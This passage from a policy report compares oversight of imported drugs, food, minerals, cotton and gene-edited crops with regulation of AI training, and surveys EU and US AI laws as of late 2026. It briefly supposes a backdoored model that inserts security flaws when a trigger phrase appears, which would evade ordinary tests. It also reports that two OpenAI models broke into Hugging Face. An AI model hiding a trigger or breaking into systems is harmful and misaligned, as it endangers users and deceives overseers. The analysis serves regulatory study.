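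The investigation also stalled further up the supply chain. Two consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and one would not let them see its laboratory or records. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and did not allow the FDA to conduct a criminal investigation there.

Part of the lasting remedy was a better test of the product. In early March 2008 the FDA published methods that could distinguish contaminated heparin from clean heparin. In October 2009 the official US standard for heparin began to require chemical analysis by both nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy and chromatography. The new tests raised s, the formula's probability of recognising a contaminated sample, from about zero to a high value. By June 2010 the FDA had taken 141 samples of imported heparin and found the contaminant in three. A good test also has to be carried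 out properly, and the FDA later sent a warning letter to a Chinese laboratory that tested heparin for this contaminant, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

### How importing countries check foreign factories

An inspector can rely on courts and police to get into a factory at home, but abroad needs the cooperation of the company and often of its government. An importing country can still control whether the goods enter its market, and most of its tools depend on that power.

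The FDA can refuse a shipment that appears, from samples or other evidence, to break the law. The importer can respond, but the FDA does not have to prove a violation first. It can also put a foreign company on an import alert, which allows officials to detain its goods without examining them. The FDA did this to seven companies during and after the heparin crisis, and they apparently stopped shipping heparin to the United States.

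At the time, the FDA did not use this power against the two consolidators that had refused full access. It recorded both visits as needing no action. Officials told GAO that a refusal alone was generally not enough to justify detaining a company's products. Congress changed the law in 2012, and a drug now counts as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection. A foreign company can still turn inspectors away, but it risks losing access to the American market.

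A country can also rely on the work of other governments. Under a mutual recognition agreement, regulators use each other's inspection reports instead of inspecting the same factory twice. Equivalence is a broader judgment that another country's controls protect consumers as well as the importer's own, even if the rules differ. The US Department of Agriculture must find a country's meat inspection system equivalent before plants there can export meat to the United States. World Trade Organization rules on food safety require members to accept different measures as equivalent if the exporting country objectively shows that they provide the importing country's chosen level of protection.

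Another approach makes a domestic company responsible. Under the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, created by the food safety law of 2011, American food importers have to analyse the hazards in what they buy and check that their suppliers control them. The checks can include factory visits, food tests and reviews of the supplier's records. The most serious hazards normally require an on-site audit every year. If a shipment has no American owner or buyer when it arrives, the foreign owner has to name an agent or representative in the United States who takes on the importer's duties, so someone is always within reach of American courts. The weakness is that the importer wants to keep its supplier, and private checks can miss a lot, as Baxter's audit in 2007 shows.

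### How many factories inspectors reach

These tools depend on information about foreign factories, and inspectors visit few of them. The figures below come from the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the 2025 fiscal year. The column for inspections by foreign regulators covers only drugs, while the other two also include medical devices.

| Location | Registered drug and device sites | FDA inspections | Foreign regulators' inspections that the FDA recognised |
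|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,553 | 218 | 0 |
| European Union | 4,830 | 227 | 368 |
| India | 1,417 | 217 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 793 | 51 | 25 |
| Other foreign countries | 7,073 | 279 | 0 |
| All foreign sites | 20,666 | 992 | 393 |

The FDA inspected about 5 per cent of foreign sites, compared with about 12 per cent of sites in the United States. These figures leave out some kinds of visit, such as inspections before a new drug is approved, and the FDA chooses sites partly by risk. Even so, the last column shows a limit of mutual recognition. It saves the FDA work in Europe, where regulators are similar to the FDA, but it contributed no inspections in China or India. The FDA can use the time it saves to visit factories elsewhere.

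The number of inspectors is another limit. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, 36 per cent fewer in total than in 2019. GAO also found that investigators had generally been leaving faster than the FDA could replace them.

Coverage of food is much lower. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, about 125,000 foreign food facilities were subject to FDA inspection. Congress had set a target that reached 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but from 2018 to 2023 the FDA averaged 917. At that pace, the FDA would need more than 130 years to visit every facility once. FDA officials called the target unrealistic. A foreign inspection costs about $38,700 on average, so meeting the target would cost more than $740 million a year.

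Inspection numbers then fell further after deep cuts in staff. *Analysis Shows FDA Foreign Facility Inspections Hit Historic Low* (Henderson, 2025) reports that by the end of July 2025 the FDA had carried out nearly 30 per cent fewer foreign food inspections than in similar periods of the previous two years. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) found that inspections were at their lowest level since 2011, apart from the pandemic. It also describes inspectors' findings from recent years, such as workers in Indonesia hauling dough in dirty buckets.

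An announced visit also gives a factory time to clean up. The FDA does not warn American food producers before an inspection but generally warns foreign ones, partly to make sure the factory is running when the inspector arrives. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad. It has since done so at drug factories in China and India, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

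Sometimes the FDA does not know that a factory exists. Hagstrom and Mizell (2026) report in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production* that in July 2026 the agency proposed rules to close a loophole that lets foreign makers of raw drug materials stay hidden from its oversight of the supply chain. The heparin workshops were an earlier example, since the FDA had incomplete information about them.

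The FDA is also returning to tests of finished medicines. A ProPublica investigation found that the agency had failed to test generic drugs regularly, including drugs from factories with serious violations and drugs that doctors had warned about. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that the agency announced in November 2026 that it would test more prescription drugs for impurities and other defects. Manufacturing rules were introduced because tests missed too much, but when inspectors can't visit most factories, tests become more valuable again because they can show which ones to inspect.

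### Which lessons apply to AI models

The sampling problem is different for AI models. Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so testing one copy tests them all, and testing does not use the model up. The situations in which people use the model vary, so p becomes the share of situations in which it misbehaves. A person can also search for the rare request that makes a model misbehave, whereas a consumer gets a contaminated tin only by chance.

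The heparin case is a closer parallel. A model with a hidden instruction to insert security flaws when a certain phrase appears would pass ordinary tests, as the false heparin did, and an attacker who knows the tests can design around them. Once scientists could compare suspect batches with clean ones, they found a way within about two months to tell them apart, before they had identified the contaminant. Similarly, an inspector who knew the phrase could easily expose the flaw. But regulators learned about the heparin because patients became ill soon after receiving it. A security flaw in a program might cause harm much later, or without anyone tracing it back to the model.

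Inspections of drug factories and AI developers differ most in timing. A drug factory makes the same product every week, so an inspector who arrives today can learn something about last month's batches and next month's. A developer usually finishes training a model before a foreign inspector could arrive, and then uses the computers for something else. The inspector would have to rely on the developer's records, which makes signed records from the time of training more valuable. A visit could still show how carefully the company works, which is useful evidence about its next model.

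HACCP and GMP also depend on knowing how to control each hazard, and AI developers do not yet know this for all of theirs. A canning company knows which temperature kills the bacteria that cause botulism. Nobody has an equally reliable way to remove hidden dispositions from a model, and the experiment with the owl-loving teacher showed that filtering the training data can fail. A regulator could still require developers to analyse hazards and keep records, but for some hazards the plan would have no proven control point. The regulator would then have to decide whether to keep the model off the market, as NASA could leave a food off the spacecraft.

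The legal tools transfer more easily. A legislature could ban the sale of a model whose developer broke certain training rules or refused an inspection, without requiring proof that the model is defective. It could also give local companies that sell access to foreign models duties like those of American food importers, including yearly audits for the most serious hazards. Import alerts are harder to copy for downloadable weights, because a download does not pass through a port where officials can detain it. Recalls are harder too, because a developer cannot retrieve the copies of a model that people have already saved, whereas Baxter could ask hospitals to return its heparin.

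Inspectors might cover AI developers more easily than food producers. The FDA lists about 125,000 foreign food facilities, while only a small number of companies train the most advanced models. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could plausibly visit all of these companies if they agreed to let inspectors in. For companies that refuse, the importing country could try to rely on the developer's own government, but this works best between countries that already trust each other's regulators. Many of the leading downloadable models come from China, where the FDA recognised no drug inspections by other regulators in 2025.

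## Conflict minerals, cotton and gene-edited plants: tracing an origin the product may not show

Chemists could eventually detect the contaminant in heparin because it was still in the finished drug. Importing countries also object to origins that leave less trace in the product, such as a mine controlled by a militia, cotton picked by forced labor, or a plant bred with gene editing. Officials have tried to establish these origins with both paper records and laboratory tests, and the right mix depends on how much evidence of the origin remains in the product.

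### Why control settled on smelters

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have fought the army and each other for more than 20 years. They earn some of their money from mines that produce gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, for example by charging miners a daily fee for access. The metals end up in solder, phone components, drill bits and jewellery.

Tin, tantalum and tungsten ores contain other minerals that can help to identify the mine they came from. A smelter removes these impurities and may combine ore from many suppliers. The resulting metal is nearly pure, so tin from a mine held by a militia is practically the same as tin from anywhere else. Gold becomes hard to trace even earlier, because miners and traders can easily separate it from the rock and melt it.

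Smelters and refiners are therefore the last businesses to handle the material while someone can still compare it with its paperwork. There are also few of them, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) calls them a "choke point" between the many small mines and the manufacturers. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic parts go back and forth between factories several times.

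### Disclosure in the United States, duties on importers in Europe

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their use of conflict minerals, but does not ban the minerals. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company first works out whether its products need any of the four metals. If they do, it makes a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin. If it has reason to believe the minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate their source and chain of custody and publish a report.

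The rule originally also required companies to describe affected products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but rejected most of the other challenges to the rule. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed disclosures in 2023, only seven submitted an audit. An American law that forced AI developers to describe their models as tainted might face a similar challenge.

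In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the investigation into the minerals' source and custody. The law firm Skadden reported in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) that this was still their position. In practice, companies therefore have to make only the initial inquiry and describe what they found, although the SEC itself could still enforce the whole rule.

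The European Union's Regulation 2017/821, which has applied since January 2021, places duties closer to the smelter, on companies that import the ores and metals rather than those that import finished phones or cars. Importers have to meet the standards of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidance most American companies also follow. Under that guidance, companies set up a management system, identify risks in their supply chains, respond to them, arrange independent audits of smelters and report every year. The rule governs how companies manage risks, so a company can still find a risk and handle it badly.

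### Tags, audits and what companies learned

In a "bag-and-tag" scheme, someone at an approved mine puts the ore into a bag and attaches a numbered tag, which is supposed to stay with the ore until export. The schemes also collect reports of alleged incidents. One organisation recorded 1,613 in a single year in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi, and classed 159 as highly serious.

A tag is weak evidence of origin if someone can put it on the wrong bag. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had allowed ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, to receive tags from approved ones. United Nations experts found that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province by late 2023, and that smugglers were taking some of the ore to Rwanda. Some companies hope to put the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to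 alter, but false entries would be as hard to alter as true ones.

The next check is the smelter audit. In the best-known programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, independent assessors examine a smelter's management and sourcing practices, and the programme publishes a list of smelters that conform. A manufacturer asks its suppliers which smelters they use and checks them against the list. About 79 per cent of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such programmes. But smelters can leave a programme, and many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. Smelters also treat their sources as trade secrets, so some programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit, and a manufacturer can learn that its smelter passed without learning where its own metal came from.

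GAO estimated from a random sample of 100 filings that 62 per cent of companies that carried out a full investigation could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. A further 33 per cent concluded that their minerals might have come from there, and none could rule it out. GAO put the share unable to confirm the source at 67 per cent in the 2015 filings (GAO 2016) and 53 per cent in the 2022 filings. These estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, so they do not clearly show progress over eight years.

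Companies did slightly better on the question that prompted the law, which was whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015 about 97 per cent of those that investigated could not say. By 2023, 15 per cent said they could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not benefited armed groups. A company that found its minerals had done so would have a strong reason to change suppliers before filing, or to describe its findings as inconclusive.

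Two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance.

### Effects on violence and livelihoods

Several researchers have tried to test whether the law reduced violence, usually by comparing parts of eastern DRC where the law should have mattered most with parts where it should have mattered less, before and after 2010. GAO did this with monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022. It adjusted for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region, mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

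GAO found no evidence that violence fell. Violence also spread to territories with small-scale gold mines. In the average affected territory with such mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 per cent from the years before the law. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

Academic studies mostly agree that fighting increased in gold-mining areas. Parker and Vadheim (2017), whose data end before 2013, found that looting and violence against civilians increased and that battles shifted towards gold areas. Stoop and colleagues (2018) found more battles and looting in territories with an average number of gold mines. One likely reason is that most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC rule does not cover. Armed groups that could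 no longer sell tin ore easily could still sell gold.

The studies disagree about the other three metals, tin, tantalum and tungsten. Bloem (2023) found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict up to 2016. But Baik and colleagues (2024) measured the change from 2014, when companies began to file, and found that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of mines for these metals. GAO generally found no such improvement, though violence fell in the territories with the fewest and the most of these mines.

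The choice of starting date may explain part of the disagreement. The Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after the American law passed. Researchers, including those at GAO, used the ban to help decide which territories the law affected most. A study that dates the law's effects from 2010 therefore cannot easily separate them from the effects of the ban.

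The evidence that miners lost work is stronger. Bloem found 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that surveyors visited between 2009 and 2017, and suggested that some unemployed miners may have joined armed groups. Many foreign buyers left the region. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" rather than a "conflict-free" market. But a 2020 study found that households near mines with traceability schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer.

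In June 2026 the two House leaders asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the disclosure requirements. The same month, Canadian Mining Journal's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* (2026) described an investigation alleging that smuggled minerals tied to the rebel group M23 were reaching major technology and car brands. Coltan is the ore of tantalum. If true, the allegation supports both critics who say the paperwork doesn't work and campaigners who want stricter checks.

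### A fingerprint for ore

Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources (BGR) has been working since 2006 on a physical check of where ore comes from. Ores from different deposits formed at different times and under different conditions, and BGR's "analytical fingerprint" uses these differences. As BGR describes the procedure, a laboratory polishes a sample of ore and identifies its minerals with an electron microscope. A laser then vaporises a little of each of about 50 grains, and a mass spectrometer measures the chemical elements and the isotopes of uranium and lead. Isotopes are versions of an element with different masses. Because uranium slowly decays into lead, the proportions of these isotopes reveal the age of the ore.

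The laboratory compares the result with reference samples from the mine named in the shipping documents. According to BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint*, the test establishes only whether the stated origin is plausible. This is much easier than finding the origin of an unlabelled bag, which would require samples from every mine it might have come from. BGR still had to collect reference samples. In the early years, its scientists examined selected mining sites and obtained samples from industrial producers and buyers around the world, according to BGR's *Coltan fingerprint*.

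The laboratory also has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, since ore varies within a single deposit. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, tried two thresholds on seven samples of cassiterite, the ore of tin. They compared each sample in turn with the other six. The looser threshold, set three standard deviations above the average difference, produced no false rejections. With the stricter one, at two standard deviations, half of the comparisons for one sample and a sixth of those for another wrongly suggested a mismatch. A looser threshold protects honest miners from false rejections but makes it easier to pass off similar ore from elsewhere.

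The fingerprint works on ore, so inspectors have to take samples before smelting. In 2021, the refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne announced a similar method for gold, which compares gold in the supply chain with profiles of ore from known mines. Neither method can show who controlled a mine when the ore was dug, because the ore's fingerprint doesn't change if a militia seizes an approved mine.

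### Cotton and the presumption of forced labour

Forced labour leaves no trace in cotton either, but the United States has addressed this with a legal presumption. A 1930 tariff law already banned imports made with forced labour. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), in force since June 2022, adds a rebuttable presumption that the ban covers anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, or by a company on an official list. Customs officers no longer have to prove how the workers were treated, but they need a reason to connect the goods with the region or a listed company.

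An importer whose goods customs has detained can show that the law does not apply, because no part of the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Or it can accept the connection and prove that nobody used forced labour. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* gives the standard of proof as "clear and convincing evidence", which is higher than the "more likely than not" usual in American civil cases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) concludes from guidance of July 2026 that sworn statements, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to satisfy customs. If an importer tries to prove the absence of forced labour, a gap in even one supplier's records can cause the whole case to fail.

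Laboratory tests can help show where cotton grew. The water that cotton plants take up contains heavy and light hydrogen and oxygen in proportions that vary with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. Some of the difference survives in the fibre after spinning and weaving, so a laboratory can compare a shirt with cotton of known origin, though blends from several regions are harder to interpret. US Customs has opened three isotope laboratories, in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the think tank CSIS. The test can indicate that cotton grew in Xinjiang, and the Act then presumes that it was produced with forced labour.

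By August 2025 customs had detained more than 16,700 shipments worth about $3.7 billion and refused entry to over 10,000 of them, according to Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025). Besides cotton, they included many other products, such as electronics, flooring and car parts. Customs now releases a smaller share of the shipments it detains. About half used to be released eventually, but with 2025 included, the average since the law began fell to about 35 per cent, as Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* reports. In the 2025 fiscal year alone, customs stopped roughly 7,325 shipments and had released about 6.5 per cent of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

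Other figures point to weaker enforcement. The value of the goods that customs stopped fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to about $183 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*. Customs was stopping more shipments, but of cheaper goods. Troutman Pepper Locke reported that by August 2026 customs had refused entry to more than 24,300 shipments, and the list of companies had grown to 187 after 43 were added at once. Part of the rise in refusals may come from a new way of counting shipments, which customs introduced in January 2026 according to Certainty Software, which sells compliance software.

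A refusal does not prove that anyone used forced labour, because the importer may only have lacked the documents. Some honest suppliers will lose business for that reason. The published figures also don't separate goods that fell outside the law from goods whose importers overcame the presumption. CSIS considers the effect on people in Xinjiang perhaps the most important measure of the law's success, and the hardest to assess.

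### Gene-edited plants and the limits of a perfect DNA test

A laboratory may be able to sequence all of a gene-edited plant's DNA and still not know how the plant was made. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, but mutations also happen naturally, and breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random ones for decades. In July 2018, in a case brought by the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that plants made with newer mutation techniques fall under the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. The older techniques kept their exemption because they have a long safety record. Developers of gene-edited crops therefore needed authorisation, labels and a method for detecting the plant.

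In 2019, the EU's network of official GMO laboratories examined whether inspectors could enforce this. It concluded that a laboratory can detect a DNA change if it knows what to look for and has reference material. But if the change affects only one or a few letters of the DNA, no test of the plant can show whether it came from gene editing, older breeding or natural mutation. Inspectors also had little chance of finding edits nobody had told them about, because the DNA of plants of the same species naturally differs in a great many places.

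In 2020, researchers supported by Greenpeace and other groups published a test for a herbicide-tolerant rapeseed from the American company Cibus, and presented it as the first test for a gene-edited crop. The laboratories' network replied that the test could find the mutation but not its cause. Cibus said the mutation had arisen by chance while it was growing the plant's cells, not through its editing technique, a claim that only the company's records could confirm or refute.

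The EU has since moved towards dropping the distinction where inspectors cannot enforce it. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on a new regulation, subject to formal adoption by both institutions. The regulation would treat edited plants much like conventional ones if their changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. Authorities would check this once, using the developer's information, and list the plants in a public database. Labels would be required on seed but not on food. Plants with more complex changes, and those edited to tolerate herbicides, would stay under the existing rules.

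This solution suits people who worry about what the plant does, since two plants with the same DNA should be equally safe to eat. It does not help people who object to gene editing itself. Organic farmers, who could not use the edited plants under the deal, would have to trust that seeds were labelled honestly.

### The three conditions, and what could meet them for AI

Tracing worked best where a mark of the origin survived processing, inspectors had reference samples, and most of the supply passed through a place they could control.

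| | Mark that survives | Reference collection | Point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tin, tantalum, tungsten** | In ore, but not in refined metal | Samples from known mines | Smelters |
| **Gold** | Weak after melting | Profiles for some mines | Refiners, but smugglers avoid many checks |
| **Xinjiang cotton** | Isotopes in the fibre, less clear in blends | Cotton of known origin | Customs |
| **Gene-edited plants** | DNA change, but often not its cause | Only for edits that developers disclose | Approval and seed sales |

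Like smelting, training an AI model blends material from many sources, and the result is a single set of weights. Unlike smelting, it can leave traces of individual sources, and the owner of a text or a model can deliberately add a statistical mark in the hope that it will survive training. But just as a mutation in rapeseed may not show how it arose, a trace of a book in a model would not show how the developer got the copy, which was the issue in the Anthropic case.

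The reference collection would consist of earlier models and training datasets. Anyone can save copies of open-weight models, so an importing country could collect those itself. It would need the developer's help to obtain closed models and private data. The K2 Team's release is like an unusually complete set of ore samples. A government could require developers who publish less to deposit material with a trusted laboratory, which would keep it confidential and use it only for comparisons.

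BGR's experience suggests that officials should first ask for a declaration of origin. Checking whether ore came from a named mine is easier than searching the world for its source, and checking a model's origin should likewise be easier if its developer has to name the earlier models and datasets it used. Officials could also punish a false declaration, even if the law did not forbid the source itself.

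The training operations of the few leading developers are the closest equivalent of the smelters, because the data and records are still separate from the finished weights at that stage. Cloud providers and sites that host downloadable models could also serve as points of control, but a hosting site is more like a port, since the weights are already finished when they arrive.

The case of gold shows the risk of partial coverage. If a country checks only the largest developers, or only text copied from the web, some of the activity may move to smaller firms or to synthetic text whose sources are harder to trace. The importing country also needs enough buying power to make developers cooperate. American customs can keep a shirt out of a very large market, but if a small country demands training records, the developer may stop offering its service there while the weights remain free to download.

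## What AI laws require of training and of finished models

AI laws mostly make developers describe how they trained their models. In the European Union, the United States and China, developers have to write plans, publish summaries and run tests. Only a few duties forbid a way of training or set a standard the finished model must meet. The table sorts the main duties as of December 2026. Its last column assumes the worst case for an importing country, which is that a developer abroad refuses to cooperate.

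| Duty | Kind of rule | Status | What officials could check on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: copyright policy** | Management rule aimed at the process | Enforceable since August 2026 | Whether crawlers ignored opt-outs, if websites kept logs |
| **EU: public summary of training data** | Disclosure about the process | Enforceable since August 2026 | Whether a summary exists and fills in the template |
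| **EU: risk duties above 10^25 FLOP** | Management rule that includes product tests | Enforceable since August 2026 | The model's behaviour, if they have enough access |
| **EU: marking of AI-made content** | Product rule | In force since August 2026 | Whether outputs carry the mark |
| **EU: ban on systems that make sexual images without consent** | Product rule | In force since 2 December 2026 | Whether the system produces them |
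| **California: AB 2013** | Disclosure about the process | In force, under challenge in court | Whether a summary exists |
| **California: SB 53** | Management rule with disclosure | In force since January 2026 | Whether the developer published its safety plan |
| **New York: RAISE Act** | Management rule with disclosure | Starts in January 2027 | Whether the developer published its safety plan |
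| **US federal order on neutral models** | Product rule for government purchases | Signed in July 2025 | How the model answers political questions |
| **China: GB/T 45654-2025** | Process rule for data, product rule for answers | In effect since November 2025 | The answers, but not the data |

The duties to publish a data summary apply to the training process but do not restrict it. A developer that disclosed training on pirated books would meet the duty to disclose, even if it had broken copyright law.

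### The European Union: duties for every general-purpose model

OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, notes that Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

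The copyright policy must cover rights holders' opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that this should apply wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. But a recital explains a law and is not itself binding, and a country's copyright law normally covers only copying within its borders. A court might therefore agree that a foreign developer needs a policy but hesitate to apply European copyright law to copies made in California. The choice of law matters because American law has no equivalent of the European opt-out, and the judge in the Anthropic case held that training on the authors' books was fair use.

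If a developer refused to show its policy, officials could ask European websites for their server logs, which might show the developer's crawler collecting pages that were closed to it. This would not work if the crawler had hidden its identity or the developer had bought the text from someone else.

The summary follows a six-page template that the Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers public and private datasets, text collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then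 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Officials can check for themselves whether a summary exists and whether the developer filled in every field, but they can rarely tell whether the answers are true. A developer could leave a pirate library off the list, and nothing in the document would reveal the omission.

### The European Union: extra duties for the largest models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer has to notify the Commission and can argue that its model should not be classified this way. Researchers disagree about how well such thresholds indicate risk.

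Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article sets no score that a model must reach. It is mainly a management rule, because the developer chooses most of the tests and decides what to do about the results.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers can also sign individual chapters. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency chapter, which Blankvoort and colleagues consider the relevant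 one for training summaries.

The weak point is that the developer supplies the figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

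Without the developer's help, officials could run their own tests on downloadable weights. For a model offered only as a service, they would have to buy access like any customer and could run only black-box tests. In either case, they could not see the developer's risk assessment or learn about an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

### The representative, and rules on outputs

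A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy, give it to the AI Office on request, and resign if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. The role resembles that of the US agent a foreign food company must name.

The arrangement has two gaps. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, so they don't give the representative the same reason to be careful that an importer of goods has. Developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't need a representative at all, so there may be nobody in Europe who holds the documents for a small downloadable model from abroad.

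The EU also has rules on outputs. Since August 2026, systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rules on outputs are easier to check from a distance because an inspector can, for example, generate a thousand pictures and look for the mark.

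The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the AI Act, also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

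### How Europe has used its powers so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

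The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the Commission expected these to continue or intensify after August. But the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and concludes that the Office expected companies to have drafted their documents, appointed their representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

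The Commission asked more specific questions after a serious incident. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. According to Uuk, by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The companies have a reason to reply because they want to keep their European customers.

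Limited staffing also constrains enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the Office to begin with safety and security. If it does, it may not turn to training summaries until later.

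If a developer ignored all of the Commission's requests for information, the Commission would have to act without it. The Commission could still restrict a commercial service, but a recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

### California's law on training data

AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or works protected by intellectual property law (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to systems released to Californians since the start of 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

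Anyone who substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer. A Californian company that fine-tunes a foreign model might therefore have to publish a summary of the training data, even if the original developer never told it what the data contained. This lets the state question a company that may not know the answer.

The published summaries describe data in broad categories. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few sources, including public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's categories are also broad. An illustrator can't tell from a phrase like "public internet data" which datasets to search for her drawings. A good summary might name a dataset and give the dates when the developer collected it.

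xAI has asked the courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and would expose trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, for which the constitutional test is easier to meet. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI. He found that the company had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, as MLex (2026) reports. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

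The court that struck down part of the conflict minerals rule objected to a label that companies had to put on their own products. AB 2013 instead requires disclosure of facts about data, and that requirement may be easier to defend. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, describes the group's brief in support of a relaxed test for such laws. A ruling for xAI could make it harder for other American states to demand information about training.

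### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so a model can be subject to the extra European duties but not the Californian ones.

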